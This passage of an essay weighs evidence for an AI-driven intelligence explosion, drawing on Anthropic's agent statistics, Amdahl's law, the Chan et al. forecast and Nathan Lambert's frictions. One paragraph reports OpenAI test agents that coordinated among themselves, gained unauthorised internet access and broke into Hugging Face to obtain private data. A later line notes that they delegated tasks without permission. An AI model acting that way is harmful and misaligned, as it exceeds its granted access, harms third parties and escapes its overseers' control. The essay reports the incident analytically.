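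Both sides can therefore cite this case as evidence. A defender of the isolated-brain view can point out that a program with no body or childhood now works in almost every subject, and that engineers have improved it largely by enlarging and retraining it. A follower of Chollet can reply that nearly everything it knows came from civilisation. Both points are accurate, and together they count against Chollet's claim that a mind is tied to one kind of body and upbringing, but support the dependence claim, that a mind needs suitable surroundings of some kind.

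For an intelligence explosion, it matters more whether a model can go beyond what people have written. When models train on their own answers in mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a set of software tests checks those answers, much as the rules of Go determined who won the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself.

Models improve much less when they have no outside feedback. Chen and colleagues describe an influential study by Huang and others, who found that language models mostly could not correct their own reasoning without such feedback, and sometimes made their answers worse. In a later study, nine models revised literary translations in seven language pairs, and the revisions improved fluency much more than accuracy. A model rereading its own work is fairly close to a brain in isolation, so these results favour Chollet's view. Newer models weaken this evidence somewhat because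 they often notice mistakes while they reason, but they acquired much of that skill through training on answers that something else had checked.

### Agents in the laboratory

Good's loop requires AI that can do AI research, so the agents now used inside AI companies are its most direct test. According to Anthropic, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

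In September 2026 Anthropic published a stricter measure, the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision. This share rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which outsiders cannot easily check. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

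Even if the figure is right, it implies a smaller acceleration than one might think. Engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law to calculate how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes

1 / (1 − p)

times as fast. With p at 26 per cent, that is 1.35 times. AI would have to take over half the work to double the pace, and 90 per cent to make it ten times as fast. This is only a rough guide, because AI also helps with the work that people still lead, and a quarter of the work may not take a quarter of the time.

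Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed from Mythos Preview, its leading model in spring 2026. Its staff had reported a fourfold gain, so doubling would take roughly a fortyfold one. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, doubts both numbers. It guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough to double progress, and reports that a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project would put the figure at about eight.

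This disagreement matters a lot in the earlier formula for research output. If thinking and experiments have equal weights, each estimate implies a different σ (how easily one can replace the other) and a different ceiling on progress when only thinking becomes faster.

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up of researchers needed to double progress | Implied σ | Ceiling on progress |
|---|---|---|---|
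| Anthropic | 40-fold | 0.51 | 2.1 times |
| AI Futures Project | 8-fold | 0.59 | 2.7 times |
| Redwood Research | 5-fold | 0.74 | 7.3 times |

In all three estimates, thinking and experiments are complements, as Chollet would expect. With a fixed supply of experiments, faster thinking could do little more than double the rate of progress on Anthropic's estimate. On Redwood's, it could make progress about seven times as fast, which would still be alarming. But the equal weights are an assumption, and better software can also reduce the resources experiments need.

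Agents have done best where people gave them a goal and a way to score the results. Anthropic tests each model it releases by asking it to make a small AI training program run faster without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

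In a harder test, agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

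Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, compared the models' suggestions with the human's choices. It rated the suggestions from the best model of November 2025 as better 51 per cent of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time. Since Anthropic had picked human mistakes, the improvement between models is more informative than the scores themselves. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions as better only about 20 per cent of the time.

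### Research without a score

Most research questions have no scoring rule. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two such questions. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

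The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question. The original researchers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and researchers who have spent months on one approach may undervalue another. Still, a fluent but empty paper is less likely to impress someone who knows the problem well than an overworked reviewer. As in Anthropic's safety experiment, the agents could write code, run experiments and interpret the output, but only Anthropic's agents could see after each attempt whether they were getting closer. That may explain the different results, though the projects differed in other ways too. It fits the difference between AlphaGo Zero, which always learned who had won, and a model that only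 rereads its own work.

OpenAI appears to have a similar division of labour, judging by its figures. In September 2026 the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks and complete those that would take a skilled person a few days. According to Help Net Security, people had still intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

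So in 2026 the loop still drew on several things that the agents did not supply:

- **Chips and electricity.** Agents run on hardware that other people build, and Anthropic lists chip production and the expansion of power grids among the things that could stall progress.
- **Experiments.** Anthropic says that progress in research at large scale depends mostly on how many experiments one can run and how quickly the results arrive.
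- **Data.** The models started from human writing, and they improved further on problems with answers that a computer could check.
- **Human judgement.** People chose the problems and decided which results to trust. They also reviewed code, and as agents wrote more of it, this became a new bottleneck at Anthropic.

Software can relieve some of these shortages. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. But a new bottleneck appeared as soon as coding became easy, almost exactly as Chollet predicted in 2017. He did not show that each new bottleneck takes long to remove.

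### Years into months

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September 2026, is the most prominent recent case for an explosion. More than twenty researchers wrote it, including Hinton, his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper defines an explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This definition is milder than growth to infinity and closer to what Good meant.

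Their argument starts from the number of researchers that AI could supply. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an agent uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of human research. That gives 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand that the leading companies now employ. The estimate assumes that AI matches the best human experts at no greater running cost than today, and that all the computing power now serving OpenAI's customers goes to research. One per cent of that computing power would still supply 200,000 researchers.

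To suggest that so many researchers would make a large difference, Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if there were a tenth as many. They say progress would slow dramatically, and they are probably right. But losing researchers can slow progress much more than adding them speeds it up. If thinking and experiments carry equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, a tenth of the thinking cuts research output to 0.18 times its original level, while ten times the thinking raises it only to 1.82 times.

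They then estimate how fast progress could accelerate after AI fully automates AI research. They use the same growth equation as Ord, with values that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated from three fields of AI research. The values averaged 1.40 for λ, the effect of adding researchers, and 1.01 for β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find. With these averages, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

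A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though, as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers usually duplicate some of one another's work. If λ is 1 and its ratio to β stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. Their conclusion still holds in that case, but it is more sensitive to the ratio, which has to be above 1. The 90 per cent interval for the ratio extends well below 1 in two of the three fields, to 0.73 in one and 0.38 in the other.

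Chan and colleagues are open about what could go wrong. Besides ideas becoming harder to find, they name several frictions:

- **Computing power for experiments.** They call the evidence mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models.
- **Data.** The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. Models can generate their own problems in mathematics and programming, but in biology they may have to wait for slow and expensive results from the real world.
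- **Tasks that resist automation.** In theory, fast enough automation elsewhere could make up for these, but no one has measured which tasks they are or how much they matter.
- **Processes that take time.** Training a leading model can take three months or more, and there is no direct evidence on how much this would hold things up.

The last of these deserves more weight than they give it. At ten times today's pace, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now, so a new model would be badly out of date before it had finished training. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving one model after its initial training, or find ways to train with less computing power, but they admit that it is unclear how far either method can go.

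They also accept that current productivity gains are too small to cause an explosion, though they think newer systems are getting close. The futurist Ramez Naam is more skeptical, and *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak even to sustain itself.

Chan and colleagues add that slow real-world processes do not always protect people, a point that critics of the explosion hypothesis tend to overlook. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus then copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and inject it into one person after another. These slow steps would hold back the defence more than the threat.

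People do not always control an AI's surroundings. In July 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. They gave themselves colleagues and a wider environment, both of which Chollet thought a mind needs. This is evidence that software can extend its surroundings, though only into other computers.

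People can still decide to stop. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable models. Chalmers thought in 2010 that motives were most likely to prevent an explosion, and a deliberate pause is an example. The pause is not evidence of how fast the loop would run without interruption.

### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models now help to build their successors but expects no explosion. He says an explosion requires the self-improvement loop to be closed, so that models can go on producing models; to amplify itself, so that each model brings a bigger improvement than the last; and to keep running without losing efficiency. He thinks friction will undermine all three conditions, and that in retrospect progress will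 look more like a straight line than an exponential.

His first friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on a single test, but a leading model has to do well at many things at once. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without damaging other abilities. He compares the present excitement to that over AutoML, a set of methods for finding network designs automatically, which never changed his job as a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022. The comparison is weak, because those methods could not read a paper or write a program. The results from Kirgis and colleagues are better evidence for his view.

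Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents can assign tasks to other agents, as OpenAI's did without permission, so human attention may not remain the limit. His more durable reason is that copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, so adding more of them soon stops helping, as with the correlated estimates of identical copies.

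The third friction is competition for resources. Many of the early gains came from experiments that cost less than a million dollars a day, and Lambert doubts that a company would let agents use billions of dollars of computing without supervision. He does not consider this a large obstacle by itself, and a company that trusted its agents might well let them. The Hugging Face incident gives companies a reason to be slower to trust their agents.

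Lambert and Anthropic agree on much of what agents can do now, but disagree about how much of AI progress consists of that kind of work. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that fundamental new ideas arrive years apart. Its example of such an idea is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Lambert agrees that AI will become extremely good at scaling and fixing. But he thinks that new kinds of AI, such as models that keep learning after their training ends, will need discoveries that current agents are unlikely to make.

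Amdahl's law implies that the share of research time that is not automated limits how much faster research can become. If setting the direction takes 5 per cent of the time and is still done by humans, research could become up to 20 times as fast, fitting years of progress into months. If half the time is spent waiting for someone to have the right idea, automating everything else would at most double the pace. Neither the number of lines of code nor the proportion of projects that Claude leads measures this share.
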